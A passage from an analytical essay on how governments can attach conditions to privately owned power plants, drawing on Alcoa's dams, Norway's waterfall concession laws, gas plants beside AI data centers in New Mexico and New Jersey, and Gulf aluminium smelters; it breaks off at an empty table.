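Quebec negotiated the Bécancour contract in 2014, two years after the Alma lockout had made the force majeure clause notorious. The clause was probably hard to remove, because Alcoa was threatening to close its Quebec smelters at the time. Despite its losses, the province didn't side with the workers. In 2019 Premier François Legault said publicly that the union should be more reasonable. The workers accepted the company's offer that July.

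### Alcoa's dams in North Carolina

Alcoa also owned four dams on the Yadkin River in North Carolina, with a combined capacity of about 210 MW. They supplied its smelter at Badin, which Alcoa mostly shut in 2002 and closed for good a few years later. The company kept the dams and sold their electricity on the wholesale market.

The dams ran under a federal license that lasted from 1958 to 2008. State officials argued that the public had let Alcoa use the river in exchange for jobs, and the jobs were gone. Governor Beverly Perdue asked the federal government to take over the dams. Federal law allows this when a license ends if the government pays the owner its net investment and certain damages, but no federal agency recommended it. The license covered the dams and the river and did not require Alcoa to keep making aluminum.

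North Carolina could still block Alcoa's new license by refusing to certify that the dams met water quality standards. It issued a certificate in 2009, revoked it in 2010 after finding that the company had withheld information, and refused another in 2013. An administrative judge ruled against the refusal in 2015. The state also sued in 2013, claiming that it owned the riverbed. A federal court found that this stretch of the river had not been navigable when North Carolina became a state, so the state had not automatically gained title to the bed. An appeals court agreed in 2017.

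The long fight did little harm to Alcoa's income, because the dams kept running on temporary yearly licenses. In 2016 the federal regulator issued a new long-term license, and early in 2017 Alcoa sold the dams to Cube Hydro, a power company, for about $240 million.

The cases in Quebec and North Carolina suggest that a company that owns its power plant can still sell electricity when it stops making its own product, and that the public can limit this only through conditions it wrote into the permit, lease or contract beforehand. The 1950 Péribonka lease had such conditions, and the government might have used them against Rio Tinto in 2012 if it had not already traded them away. The federal license in North Carolina had no conditions about the smelter.

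### What changes when the plant burns gas

The first half of the rule is weaker for a gas plant, because its owner has no water right and gains little from selling electricity after paying for fuel. If the data center stops, the owner can sell the equipment instead. Crusoe's order from Boom Supersonic and Anthropic's purchase of generator orders imply prices of roughly $1 million to $2 million per megawatt.

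| | Company-owned dam | Gas plant beside a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Main public permissions | Water rights, for decades or forever | Air permit before construction; land for a pipeline |
| Cost of running for an outside buyer | Almost nothing | Fuel for every megawatt-hour |
| What the owner can sell after a stop | Electricity, if the grid will take it | Mostly the machines |
| Chances for the public to reopen the terms | Rare | More frequent; a federal operating permit lasts up to five years |

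A gas plant therefore gives the public more chances to intervene than a dam does. Two American projects show how much the public can gain from those chances.

### The pipeline for Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a data center that Oracle and OpenAI plan near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico, is to have 2.45 GW of its own gas-fed fuel cells. According to Thomas, Doña Ana County approved $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds and a 30-year property tax abatement for the project, and a 2025 state law exempted private power systems like this one from renewable energy requirements. After local opposition, Oracle and its partner changed their plan from gas turbines to the fuel cells, which emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide.

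The project still needed gas. Energy Transfer, a Texas pipeline company, asked to cross state trust land, which the state holds mainly to earn money for schools. The land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused in March 2026 and in July rejected a request to reconsider (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*). Her reasons included environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would receive (D'Ammassa, 2026, *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*). KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026) reports that she also argued the pipeline would benefit the project's investors but not state lands.

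The revenue was small because a fee for crossing land normally reflects the value of the land, not the crossing's much greater value to the project. If a quarter of the planned capacity were ready and waiting for gas, each month's delay would cost about $500 million in revenue, at the low end of Thomas's estimate of what AI data centers earn. A land office that could charge for the value of the route would have had a very strong bargaining position, but Garcia Richard could only accept or refuse an ordinary application.

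Her refusal delayed the pipeline but did not end it. By August its expected completion had slipped to February 2027, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). Garcia Richard cannot run for a third consecutive term, and her successor, who takes office in January, may see the matter differently. Oracle has also considered bringing in gas by truck, according to an October report, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Trucks could help start the site but could not deliver enough gas to run it. If the fuel cells turn half of the gas's energy into electricity, 100 MW would need about 20 tankers of liquefied gas a day, and the full plant nearly 500.

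The air permit is a separate obstacle. The application projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, about twice Albuquerque's (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). The state Supreme Court halted the permit process in August, then unanimously let it resume in September and rejected two challenges (KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*). The process was delayed again in October, while construction continued (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*).

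The state had not decided on the permit by the end of October. Neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on whether the schedule was realistic, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). Every month of construction makes a refusal more expensive for the investors and probably harder politically for the state.

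### The air permit at Vineland

DataOne started generating power in Vineland, New Jersey, before it dealt with the permits. According to a letter from DataOne to the state, which Simon (2026, *REVEALED*) obtained through a records request, generators began arriving in July 2025. Sixteen started up in October and another sixteen in February 2026, and all 62 had run by June. State inspectors visited in December 2025 and reported seeing no generators. They found them on July 29, 2026, and a month later a news drone filmed at least 45 running.

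New Jersey requires a permit before construction for any site that could emit more than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Two experts calculated for Simon that the generators could emit more than 1,500 tons a year at full use. One of them, Xiaomeng Jin of Rutgers University, estimated that the generators had already emitted about 140 tons. DataOne argued that the generators needed no permits.

The state's $1.07 million fine was tiny beside the site's expected revenue and small for each unit of power generated. The generators had run for a combined 46,000 hours by the time inspectors noticed them. Their total capacity is nearly 123 MW, or about 2 MW each, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NJ Hits Vineland Data Center with $1.07M Fine Over 62 Gas Generators* (2026). At full output they would have produced about 91,000 MWh, which makes the fine about $12 per MWh, or $23 at half output.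 A developer could treat either amount as an ordinary cost of power.

The state gave DataOne 45 days to obtain permits, and that period ended on November 6. DataOne could ask for a hearing to contest the order, according to Hayes (2026), in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*. It was unclear from press reports by early December whether DataOne had obtained the permits. The company says it already has approval for the fuel cells that are to replace the generators. Nebius switched on the first block of fuel cells in October, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius Group Powers Up First Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Block*.

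Delay hurts a company much less when its plant is already running. At Yadkin, Alcoa could wait eight years for a license because the dams earned money the whole time. Jupiter loses from every month of waiting because it has no gas. DataOne put itself in Alcoa's position by starting without permits. New Jersey could have ordered an immediate shutdown, but that would have stopped an operating data center, so the state's best opportunity to act had passed before its inspectors saw the machines. A rule that no generator may start without a permit is much more effective if someone checks the site while the generators are arriving.

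### Where the dependence goes

A company that generates its own power still depends on the state, but on different officials. A company that buys from a utility depends on the utility and its regulator, which can negotiate over price, minimum payments and contract length. A company with its own gas plant depends on an air regulator, whoever owns the land under the pipeline, and the courts that hear disputes involving either.

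Each of these can stop or delay a project, but usually only for reasons within its own field. An air regulator can demand cleaner equipment, but it normally can't ask for jobs or a promise to supply the town in an emergency. North Carolina tried to use a water quality certificate to settle a dispute over jobs and lost. The new arrangement therefore gives the public more chances to reject a project but fewer to negotiate its terms. Offices can also disagree with each other, as New Mexico's county, legislature and land commissioner did.

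The company gains most from owning the plant when the plant is running, has a secure fuel supply and needs nothing new. The company is weakest before the first gas arrives, when the refusal of a single pipeline crossing can hold up billions of dollars of equipment. If it later requests a grid connection, the utility and its regulator can negotiate again, including over whether anyone must buy the plant's power if the data center stops operating.

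## Set the conditions of the permit: Norway

Quebec traded away its conditions on the Péribonka stations, and North Carolina never had any that tied the Yadkin dams to the smelter. Norway's parliament left individual ministers less room to make such mistakes by writing a standard set of conditions into law between 1906 and 1917. Anyone who wanted to buy a large waterfall had to accept them. Some of these conditions make little sense for a gas plant beside a data center, but together they cover most of what a government can require of a private power plant's owner.

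### The concession laws of 1906 to 1917

In Norway a river belongs to the owner of the land under it. Around 1900 a farmer could sell a waterfall much as he could sell a field, and the buyers were mostly foreign because Norwegians lacked the money to build large power stations. Foreign firms owned most of the waterfalls then in use, according to *Innstilling til Odelstinget frå energi- og miljøkomiteen*, a 2008 report by the energy committee of the Storting, Norway's parliament. Norway had left its union with Sweden in 1905 and was wary of foreign control.

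In 1906 the Storting required foreign buyers, and all limited companies, to obtain a concession before acquiring a waterfall. A concession is a government's permission to use a public resource, or, as here, a private one in which the public has an interest, for a set term and on conditions. In 1909 the Storting added reversion, under which the plant passes to the state without payment when the concession ends. This rule did not apply to Norwegian individuals until 1917. Norway's Supreme Court upheld reversion without compensation in a ruling that Wikipedia's *1918 Waterfall Case (Norway)* calls a constitutional landmark.

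The main conditions appear in Norway's *Industrial Licensing Act* (1917), which the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy has published in English as it stood in 2004:

- Anyone except the state needs a license for a waterfall of more than 4,000 natural horsepower, a measure of the river's theoretical power that comes to about 3 MW.
- A private license lasts up to 60 years. The waterfall, dams, tunnels, power station and even the workers' housing then go to the state, in full working order.
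- The owner must start building within five years and finish within five more. After that it may not stop the plant for three years in a row, or run it below a third of its capacity for that long.
- The owner must sell up to 10% of the power to the surrounding municipalities and counties, and may have to sell another 5% to the state. The price reflects the average cost at a sample of Norwegian hydropower stations.
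- The owner pays yearly fees, based on the river's power, to the state and to local governments, which should spend them mainly on local business development.
- If the owner uses the power for industry, the ministry may forbid it to export its products below world prices or to import materials above them.
- A private buyer of the plant needs a new license and takes over the old end date.
- The government can revise the terms after 30 years, and the owner must submit to inspections.

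Iceland could have used Norway's rule on import prices in its dispute with Alusuisse over alumina. Norway's rule against idle plants would not have helped Quebec at Alma, because it doesn't count time lost to strikes or lockouts.

The municipal share was originally meant to guarantee small rural communities a supply of power when they competed with cities for it. Many of them now resell the power when prices are high, according to Parmer's *Hydropower Policy and Energy Saving Incentives*, so the right to buy at cost has become a source of income. If a municipality can buy 100 GWh a year at 0.12 Norwegian kroner (NOK) per kilowatt-hour and sell it at NOK 0.50, it earns NOK 38 million a year.

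### Frøystul, a plant that has already reverted once

When a license ended on March 14, 1984, part of Norsk Hydro's Frøystul power station and its waterfall, on the Måna river in Telemark, passed to the state without payment. The state kept its share for nine years and then let Norsk Hydro buy it back. The terms are in the 1993 license from Nærings- og energidepartementet, then the ministry of industry and energy, *Ervervskonsesjon for overtakelse av statens eierandel i Frøystul kraftverk i Telemark fylke*.

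The new 60-year term was backdated to 1984, so the company received just under 51 years. On March 14, 2044, half of the waterfall and station will go to the state, again without payment. Norsk Hydro may not transfer the license, and it may not close the plant without the state's consent. It had to pay NOK 5 million into business funds for two municipalities, Tinn and Vinje. Its yearly fees are NOK 24 per natural horsepower, which would come to less than NOK 2 million even if the station ran at full output all year.

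The clause on the public's share of the power has much stronger penalties than most of the others. If Norsk Hydro fails to deliver that share, it owes twice the official price for every missing kilowatt-hour, and the state may run the plant at the company's expense. The fine for most other breaches is only NOK 1,000 a day or NOK 5,000 per breach, and inflation has eroded both amounts since 1993. New Jersey's fine at Vineland had a similar weakness. The Norwegian license is better protected because the ministry can withdraw it after repeated breaches of its main conditions.

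In return the company could rebuild. It opened a new 50 MW station in 1995, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Frøystul hydroelectric plant*. The state can revise the terms after 30 years, but Norsk Hydro then has three months to give up the license if it dislikes the new terms.

By 2004 about ten plants had reverted to the state in the ordinary way, and it had sold most of them to public companies. It sold or leased four back to their former owners.

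### Whether reversion deters investment

Reversion costs an investor very little at the start of a long license term. If an investment brings in the same income every year forever, and the investor discounts future income at 6% a year, the share of its value that comes from income after the license ends is 1 ÷ 1.06ⁿ, where n is the number of years left.

| Years left on the license | Share of the investment's value that goes to the state |
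|---|---|
| 60 | 3% |
| 25 | 23% |
| 10 | 56% |

A company deciding whether to build a dam can nearly ignore a 3% loss. But if it replaces a turbine ten years before the license ends, it loses more than half the value, so by then it will probably do only what the license requires.

The Norwegian government recognized this problem. An owner with fewer than 25 years left could negotiate an early reversion, giving up the plant at once and buying it back at market value for another 50 years. The state used this arrangement widely to keep owners investing, according to Stortinget. The drawback for the public was that a plant that changes hands on paper every few decades never really becomes public property.

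Norsk Hydro made a broader complaint in 2008, when the Storting was about to abolish early reversion. About two-thirds of the company's power production was subject to reversion, and Hydro argued that the new law would make major investments in Norwegian aluminum almost impossible. It said an expansion of its Karmøy smelter was unlikely to go ahead. Members of the committee's majority replied that license holders had always known when their licenses would end.

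Later events give each side some support. The financial crisis hit the aluminum industry within weeks of the vote, so the fate of the Karmøy expansion proves little. The company opened a new production line there in 2018, but it was a pilot line with heavy public funding. Norsk Hydro (2025) announced a NOK 2.5 billion pumped storage plant at Illvatn, which it called its largest hydropower investment since 2004. The long gap fits the company's argument, but the low power prices of the 2010s could also explain it. Tax rules matter too, because they reduce Illvatn's net cost to about NOK 1.2 billion. Hydro has also been studying a major upgrade of its plants at Rjukan, including Frøystul, less than 20 years before half of Frøystul reverts. On balance, reversion seems to weaken the case for late upgrades but have little effect on the decision to build.

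### The 2007 ruling and the law that answered it

Norway gave licenses without an end date to companies with at least two-thirds public ownership. Other owners received time-limited licenses, and their plants reverted to the state when the licenses expired. In 2006 the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks whether Norway follows the rules of the European single market, took the government to court over this difference.

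Norway argued that it was free to choose public ownership of its rivers. The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2007) accepted that freedom but found that the law did not establish public ownership, because the state still licensed private owners and had sold plants that had reverted to it back to them. The court concluded that the law's aim was public control, which Norway had to justify on other grounds, such as a secure electricity supply or environmental protection.

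Reversion also failed that test. The court reasoned that, until the license ends, reversion gives the state no control that it doesn't already have as a regulator. In a crisis, the government could instruct every producer, with or without a concession. The court therefore found the unequal treatment unlawful. Its reasoning is useful outside Norway because it distinguishes between the powers a state gets by owning a plant later and the powers it needs while a private company is running it.

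Norway could have put a time limit on public owners as well, but a proposal to do so in 2002 had met fierce opposition. Instead, the government stopped giving new licenses to private owners, first by decree in August 2007 and then by law in September 2008. Private investors may still own up to a third of a publicly controlled company. The law ended early reversion and let existing private owners either keep their plants until their licenses expired or sell them to a public company, which could then hold them without a time limit. The EFTA Surveillance Authority (2010) accepted these changes and closed the case.

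The committee considered two compromises, and the majority rejected both. One would have let companies keep their power plants permanently as long as they used the electricity for local industry. The other would have moved all the end dates to 2069. Its supporters argued that owners with little time left would otherwise have to sell cheaply to a small group of public buyers.

### How Røldal-Suldal avoided reversion

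Norsk Hydro held the Røldal-Suldal power stations in western Norway, which produce about 3 TWh a year, under a license granted in December 1962 and due to expire in December 2022. In October 2020 the company agreed to merge them with the power stations of Lyse, a utility owned by 14 municipalities. Lyse would own 74.4% of the new company, enough to meet the two-thirds rule, and Norsk Hydro 25.6%. In June 2021 the government removed the license's time limit, as Olje- og energidepartementet's *RSK Holding AS, Lyse Kraft DA og Hydro Energi AS* (2021) records.

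Norsk Hydro's *Hydro and Lyse to establish hydropower company* gives the new company's normal output as 9.5 TWh a year, so Norsk Hydro's 25.6% share is about 2.4 TWh. Norsk Hydro gave up stations it would have lost within about two years and received a permanent share equal to roughly four-fifths of their output. Lyse also benefited, because it got control of the stations without waiting for the state to choose their next owner.

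The municipalities that had given up their rivers, Suldal and Ullensvang, were not among Lyse's owners. According to *Representantforslag frå stortingsrepresentant Sofie Marhaug om full revisjon av Røldal-Suldal kraftanlegg*, a 2022 motion in the Storting, they could have received up to a third of the value under the old rules. Suldal had expected 100 to 200 GWh of power a year, worth NOK 5 million to 30 million. It complained that most of the promised jobs had disappeared, leaving about 30 in the two municipalities. Norsk Hydro had earlier stayed out of a review of older licenses, arguing that the Røldal-Suldal license would need a full renewal in 2022.

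Ullensvang's mayor, Roald Aga Haug, told Europower, a Norwegian energy news site, that if the deal was legal, reversion in Norway was finished. He was probably right about large private plants, whose owners can now make the same kind of deal, although the reversion rule still stood in 2025 (Sandvik, Tannum and Sperre, *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2025*). The state reached its goal of public ownership, but the host municipalities' benefit depended on the state's claim, so they lost something they had expected for decades. A government that promises a community a benefit when a permit ends should give the community its own right to it.

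### What binds a data center in the United States

The American rules are much newer and come from several authorities. Seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) accepted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on March 4, 2026. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, they will "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need and pay for new power lines that serve their sites. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. The proclamation contains no penalty and leaves the negotiations voluntary. The administration expanded the pledge in July, but a company's promise still becomes enforceable only when it is written into a contract, a permit or a utility's approved rates.

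AEP Ohio's large-load tariff is enforceable and requires 12 years of minimum payments. A data center that requests 500 MW must pay for at least 425 MW, even if it uses only 200 MW. After Ohio's regulator approved the tariff, requests to the utility fell by more than half, to about 13,000 MW, which suggests that many developers had been reserving capacity they might never use. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't own power plants, so the payments mainly protect other customers from the cost of unused lines. A site that runs entirely on its own gas plant doesn't make these payments.

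A 2025 Texas law requires new customers that draw 75 MW or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency, before it has to cut off homes. The law also lets the operator tell some sites to switch to their backup generators. It applies whether or not the customer has signed an agreement, but it has little effect on a site with no grid connection.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, an older federal power over private generators, lets the energy secretary order plants to run and lines to connect during an emergency. In January 2026, during a severe winter storm, the Department of Energy authorized grid operators to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. An order that conflicts with environmental limits lasts up to 90 days, though the department can renew it. A missing power line can't be built in time to carry out such an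 order, so these orders too work best where a connection already exists.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity, is still working out its rules. In June 2026 it ordered the regional grid operators to defend their rules for connecting large customers or propose better ones. In October it rejected most of a separate plan from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM wanted to cut power first to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that this proposal intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

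The grid operators replied to the June orders on November 16. PJM proposed studying new power plants and large customers together in a one-year review. Others focused on customers that can reduce their use, rules for bringing new capacity, and making costs clearer (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The proposals will not be binding until FERC approves them.

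| Norwegian condition | Nearest American rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| End date and reversion | None; a federal air permit needs renewal at least every five years | Nobody, for reversion |
| Share of power at cost for local governments | None; some local agreements include payments | Only companies that signed one |
| Yearly fee based on capacity | Property tax, which local governments often reduce | Owners, where no exemption applies |
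| Duty to build on time and keep running | AEP Ohio's minimum payments | Data centers on its grid |
| State consent to close | Exit fees in some tariffs and contracts | Customers under those terms |
| Emergency instructions to producers | Texas law and federal emergency orders | Mainly sites with a grid connection |

American states also have no general rule like Norway's that a new owner must apply for a license and accept the old end date. American rules do more to make customers pay for the capacity they reserve, because Norwegian law deals mainly with the owner of a resource and a data center mainly affects other people's electricity supply.

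### When a data center's own plant protects other customers

The pledge assumes that other customers are safe if AI companies supply themselves. Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, built a simple model that helps to check this. Existing customers value an extra unit of electricity less the more they already use. If they use an amount q, the value of the next unit is a − bq, where a is the value of the first unit and b measures how quickly the value falls. Each unit costs c to generate and r in plant capacity. In an efficient market customers use electricity until its value equals its full cost:

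a − bq = c + r

The price is then c + r, and the power plants are just large enough to meet demand. Now a data center connects and takes an amount D before anyone can build a new plant. Existing customers must use D less, and the price has to rise until they do. In this model it rises by b × D.

Suppose a region uses 10,000 MW at $50 per MWh, of which $30 is for generation and $20 is for capacity, and that a 10% price increase reduces consumption by 2%, which makes b equal to 0.025. A 500 MW data center then raises the price by $12.50, or 25%, although it takes only 5% of the supply. Existing customers pay about $1 billion more a year for the electricity they still use, and most of that goes to the owners of existing power plants.

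If the data center pays for 500 MW of new capacity that runs whenever the data center does, the price returns to $50 per MWh. Crampes and Estache find that existing customers recover their losses in the long run only if the newcomer finances its own capacity and doesn't have excessive bargaining power. Bargaining power matters because if a company negotiates a price of $40 for power that costs $50, somebody else has to pay the difference, which for 500 MW is $5,000 an hour.

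By the same arithmetic, a promise of self-supply can fail. If the company buys the output of an existing plant, the plant's former customers face the same shortage as if the data center had joined the grid. If it connects to the grid two years before its own plant is ready, customers pay the higher price until then. If the plant delivers only 450 MW and the grid supplies the other 50 MW, the price rises by $1.25.

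The model leaves out power lines and holds c and r constant. Both assumptions currently make private generation look better than it is. If orders for private plants push up the price of turbines, r rises for every utility that needs a new plant, and if those plants push up the price of gas, c rises too. A $5 increase in r would raise the long-run price by $5 for everyone, even if every data center were off-grid. Self-financed generation is still a good condition for a permit, but officials should require that the capacity be new and ready before the site draws heavily on the grid, and that the data center pay for the backup as well.

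### Terms to consider for an AI company's plant

A 60-year permit would have little effect on gas engines that may last 25 years. A term of 15 or 20 years would let the government review the plant after a grid connection arrives. Lenders will want a term at least as long as their loans, and owners will invest less near the end of it. This drop in investment is a smaller problem here than in Norway, because a company can add small engines and replace chips in stages.

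If the whole plant reverted to the state, the state would get worn machinery and a fuel bill. The grid connection and the pipeline route are more likely to keep their value, as the connection at Hawesville did after its smelter closed. Following Norway's rule on idle plants, a government could require an owner to give up connection capacity it has not used for three years. Developers would object that this makes the site harder to borrow against, so the clause should allow for repairs and a change of tenant.

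Norwegian municipalities gain from buying power at cost because old dams produce it for far less than the market price. A gas plant rarely has such a margin, so the right to buy 10% of its output at cost might be worth nothing. A yearly fee per megawatt is a simpler way to give the public a share, and it avoids the problem Iceland had with companies shifting profits. A fee of $100,000 per megawatt would be less than 1% of what Microsoft pays Nebius at Vineland. But a fixed fee would still be due if AI revenue fell, and the developer who owes it may have less money than the lab using the site. Some states also compete to approve such projects quickly, which limits what any one of them can charge.

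Spare power from a private plant can help a region through a shortage, and a ban on sales would waste it. To prevent a windfall like Kaiser's, a permit could allow sales but give the public a share of the income above a set price. The case for sharing income is stronger for a site that gets discounted grid power than for a plant that buys its own gas at the market price, because the plant's owner has received no cheap public resource. The permit could also require notice when the owner rents the computing to a new company, since that may change who is responsible for the site.

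**The permit should say what happens in an emergency.** The IEA estimates that a 500 MW site with its own gas plant would have 150 to 350 MW in reserve. In a winter storm, a government could ask the company for some of that reserve, or ask it to cut the data center's use and release more. Norway's government can instruct every producer, and a similar rule for private plants would avoid a dispute during the storm. The company could fairly object that the reserve protects it against breakdowns and that a megawatt-hour of computing can earn more than $1,000. The permit should therefore limit the hours of emergency supply, set the payment in advance and settle whether emergency running counts against the plant's pollution limits. An off-grid site can help only if someone builds a connection, which may cost more than the occasional help is worth.

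Norway requires consent before an owner closes a plant, but no permit can make a bankrupt company keep running one. A deposit, or a guarantee from a company with enough money, is safer than relying on consent. It should cover removing the equipment and any grid or pipeline costs that other customers would otherwise have to pay. The argument against large deposits is that they favor the richest companies and tie up money that could go into construction. To limit this, an official can reduce the deposit each year as the company pays off the shared equipment. If a developer holds the permit, the official should ask whether the AI lab will also guarantee the payments.

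Anyone can read the Frøystul license, including its end date, fees and penalties, but Ullensvang could not see all the documents behind the Røldal-Suldal merger and complained to the ministry. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information private, because hourly power use can reveal when a lab is training a model, and detailed site plans can help an attacker. Those reasons don't apply to the length of a permit, the minimum payments, the guarantor's name or the conditions for changing the terms. A government can publish these and still keep confidential the operating data that regulators need for other purposes.

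## Allow for state ownership and attack: the Gulf

Norway's conditions worked because the owners of its power plants needed the state's permission. In the Gulf, governments own most of the smelters, the power plants beside them and the gas those plants burn, so a concession would be an agreement between two parts of the same state. Such sites can also be attacked in a war. On March 28, 2026, Iranian missiles and drones hit the Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi, which had made more than twice as much aluminum in 2025 as the whole United States.

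### Turning spare gas into metal

Around 1970 Gulf producers had few uses for the natural gas that came up with their oil. Their populations were small, no pipelines ran to rich customers, and hardly any plants could liquefy gas for export, so the producers burned much of it at the wells. Electricity made from that gas cost little more than the power plant. Governments also wanted work that would outlast the oil, especially in Bahrain, whose reserves were already declining.

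Bahrain founded Alba in 1968 with a group of foreign investors, and the smelter made its first metal in 1971. Dubai followed with Dubai Aluminium (Dubal), which started production at Jebel Ali in 1979. Each place had about 200,000 people when it planned its smelter. Alba's original capacity of 120,000 tonnes a year would have needed more than 200 MW with the cells of the time, probably more than everyone else in Bahrain used. No local grid could supply a load that size, so both smelters ran their own gas-fired stations.

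Dubal's power station also produced drinking water. A simple gas turbine loses most of its fuel's energy as hot exhaust, and Dubal used that heat to distill seawater. The plant could make about 25 million gallons a day and supplied the city, so Dubai had a reason to keep the station running even when aluminum prices were low.

Dubal and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala built a smelter on the same model at Al Taweelah in Abu Dhabi, which opened in 2009. Dubal and the Al Taweelah smelter company merged in 2014 to form Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA), which Abu Dhabi and Dubai own in equal shares through their investment funds.

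### Bargaining inside the state

Where one government owns both the gas and the smelter, the gas price mostly determines how profit is split between the state's gas company and its smelter. A power plant that turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity burns about 95 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas for each tonne of aluminum. Each extra dollar per MMBtu therefore raises the smelter's costs and the gas company's revenue by about $95 per tonne, or about $150 million a year at a smelter the size of Al Taweelah.

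Such a transfer rarely stays entirely within the state. Bahrain raised the gas price for its industries yearly from 2015, taking it from $2.25 to $4 per MMBtu by 2021, which added about $165 to the cost of each tonne of aluminum Alba made. Bahrain's sovereign wealth fund owns about 69% of Alba, and a Saudi company and private investors hold the rest. Of every $100 the government gained from the increase, about $31 came from the other shareholders.

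Gas is also no longer spare in the UAE, which has imported it from Qatar by pipeline since 2007. Any gas that a smelter gets cheaply is gas the country could have used elsewhere. A government may still think the jobs are worth it, but it can give this support without a vote or a published contract like Iceland's from 1966.

Insiders can exploit the secrecy. In 2014 an Alcoa subsidiary pleaded guilty in the United States to bribing Bahraini officials through a middleman who sold alumina to Alba at inflated prices. Alcoa agreed to pay $384 million. The scheme became public largely because Alba had sued Alcoa in an American court in 2008.

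### EGA agrees to sell its power plant

On November 27, 2025, EGA agreed to sell the 3.1 GW power station at Al Taweelah, along with its water plant, for $1.9 billion. TAQA, Abu Dhabi's state-controlled energy company, and Dubal Holding, an arm of Dubai's investment fund, will each buy half. EWEC, the state company that buys and sells all of Abu Dhabi's bulk electricity, will take the station's output until 2049, and EGA will buy 23 TWh a year from the grid for 24 years, making it the grid's largest customer (TAQA, 2025).

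Nearly the same governments are on both sides of this sale, in nearly the same proportions, so the price matters much less to them than to EGA. They still took a long time to agree. In March 2022, EGA announced a plan to sell 6,474 MW of generating capacity at Jebel Ali and Al Taweelah, which needed approval in both emirates (EGA 2022). The deal they signed 44 months later covered only Al Taweelah. Iceland and Alusuisse took about as long to settle their 1980s dispute, although Alusuisse was a foreign company threatening to leave.

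The sale should give EGA cash and cleaner power. The price is about $610,000 per megawatt, compared with about $1.4 million for Entergy's new plants in Louisiana, but parts of the Al Taweelah station are more than 15 years old. By the end of 2028 EGA could make almost half of its metal with solar or nuclear electricity, and some customers pay extra for such metal. EGA and EWEC will also share the savings from running the station as part of the grid. Until now the station has had to match the smelter's demand day and night. EWEC will be able to turn it down at midday, when solar power is plentiful, while the smelter keeps running.

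In exchange, EGA gives up control of its main source of power and depends on a contract with a state company, at a price neither has published. EGA will still help run the station through an operating company it will own jointly with TAQA.

#### Which smelter the contract covers, and whether the sale closed

The 23 TWh is almost certainly for Al Taweelah alone. At 14 MWh per tonne, it would make 1.64 million tonnes of aluminum, and the Al Taweelah smelter produced 1.6 million in 2025, according to The National's *Emirates Global Aluminium says damage from Iran strike will take up to a year*. EGA's total sales that year were 2.84 million tonnes, which would need about 40 TWh. Its Jebel Ali smelter is in Dubai, which has a separate utility, and still relies on its own power station.

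The companies expected to close the sale early in 2026. According to EGA's half-year statement, published in Steel Technology as *EGA delivers resilient H1 2026 performance, maintaining operational and supply chain continuity* (2026), the company was still working through the remaining conditions in mid-August and expected $1.7 billion, $200 million less than the announced price. EGA therefore still owned the station when Iran attacked, and probably bore the loss.

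#### How long self-supply lasts

Al Taweelah had generated its own power for 16 years when EGA agreed to stop, while Jebel Ali still generates its own after 47 years. This suggests that how long a smelter has supplied itself has little to do with the decision. EGA gave up self-supply where the grid had become large and clean enough to provide something its own station could not, and where a utility wanted the station.

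Utilities may also take over some of the gas plants beside American data centers, but fewer than the Gulf example implies. Al Taweelah's station is a large combined-cycle plant, and a utility has much less use for dozens of truck-sized generators. The Gulf owners could also agree among themselves on how to divide the gains. An American regulator who expects a grid connection could give the utility an option to buy the plant at a price set by formula. The utility should be free to refuse, because otherwise its customers could end up paying for generators that made sense only until the connection arrived.

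### The attack of March 28

The United States and Israel were at war with Iran by then. Argus Media's *Al Taweelah smelter repair to take up to a year* (2026) reports that air raids had hit two Iranian steelmakers and power infrastructure the day before the attack. Iran may have chosen the smelter in retaliation. It attacked Alba on the same day as the smelter.

Accounts of the damage at Al Taweelah differ. Abu Dhabi's media office reported three fires after a successful interception and six workers with minor to moderate injuries, according to Khaleej Times' *CEO of EGA says deeply disturbed by Iranian attack*. EGA reported "significant damage" to the site as a whole and said it had evacuated everyone and shut everything down, including the power station. The state news agency's report in Sharjah 24's *EGA assesses impact of Iranian attacks on Al Taweelah site* (2026) lists the power station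 among the damaged units, and AL Circle's *EGA updates on Al Taweelah's aluminium operations after the recent Iranian attack* lists the power and metal-handling units among the worst affected. EGA estimates that restoring production at the whole site will cost about $400 million, and it still expects to sell the station for more than four times that, so the station was probably damaged but not destroyed.

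Losing power did much of the harm. The smelter had an uncontrolled shutdown and metal solidified inside the potlines, according to SMM's *EGA Al Taweelah Smelter to Take Up to 12 Months* (2026). Crews have had to clear and restart 1,262 cells, and the plant has been remelting the frozen metal they remove, Aletihad (2026) reports. EGA declared force majeure on some of its products, according to The National's *EGA declares force majeure for certain products after Taweelah plant hit* (2026). Force majeure clauses are meant for events like this attack, not for events like a lockout in Quebec.

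| Date in 2026 | Cells running | Share of the smelter |
|---|---|---|
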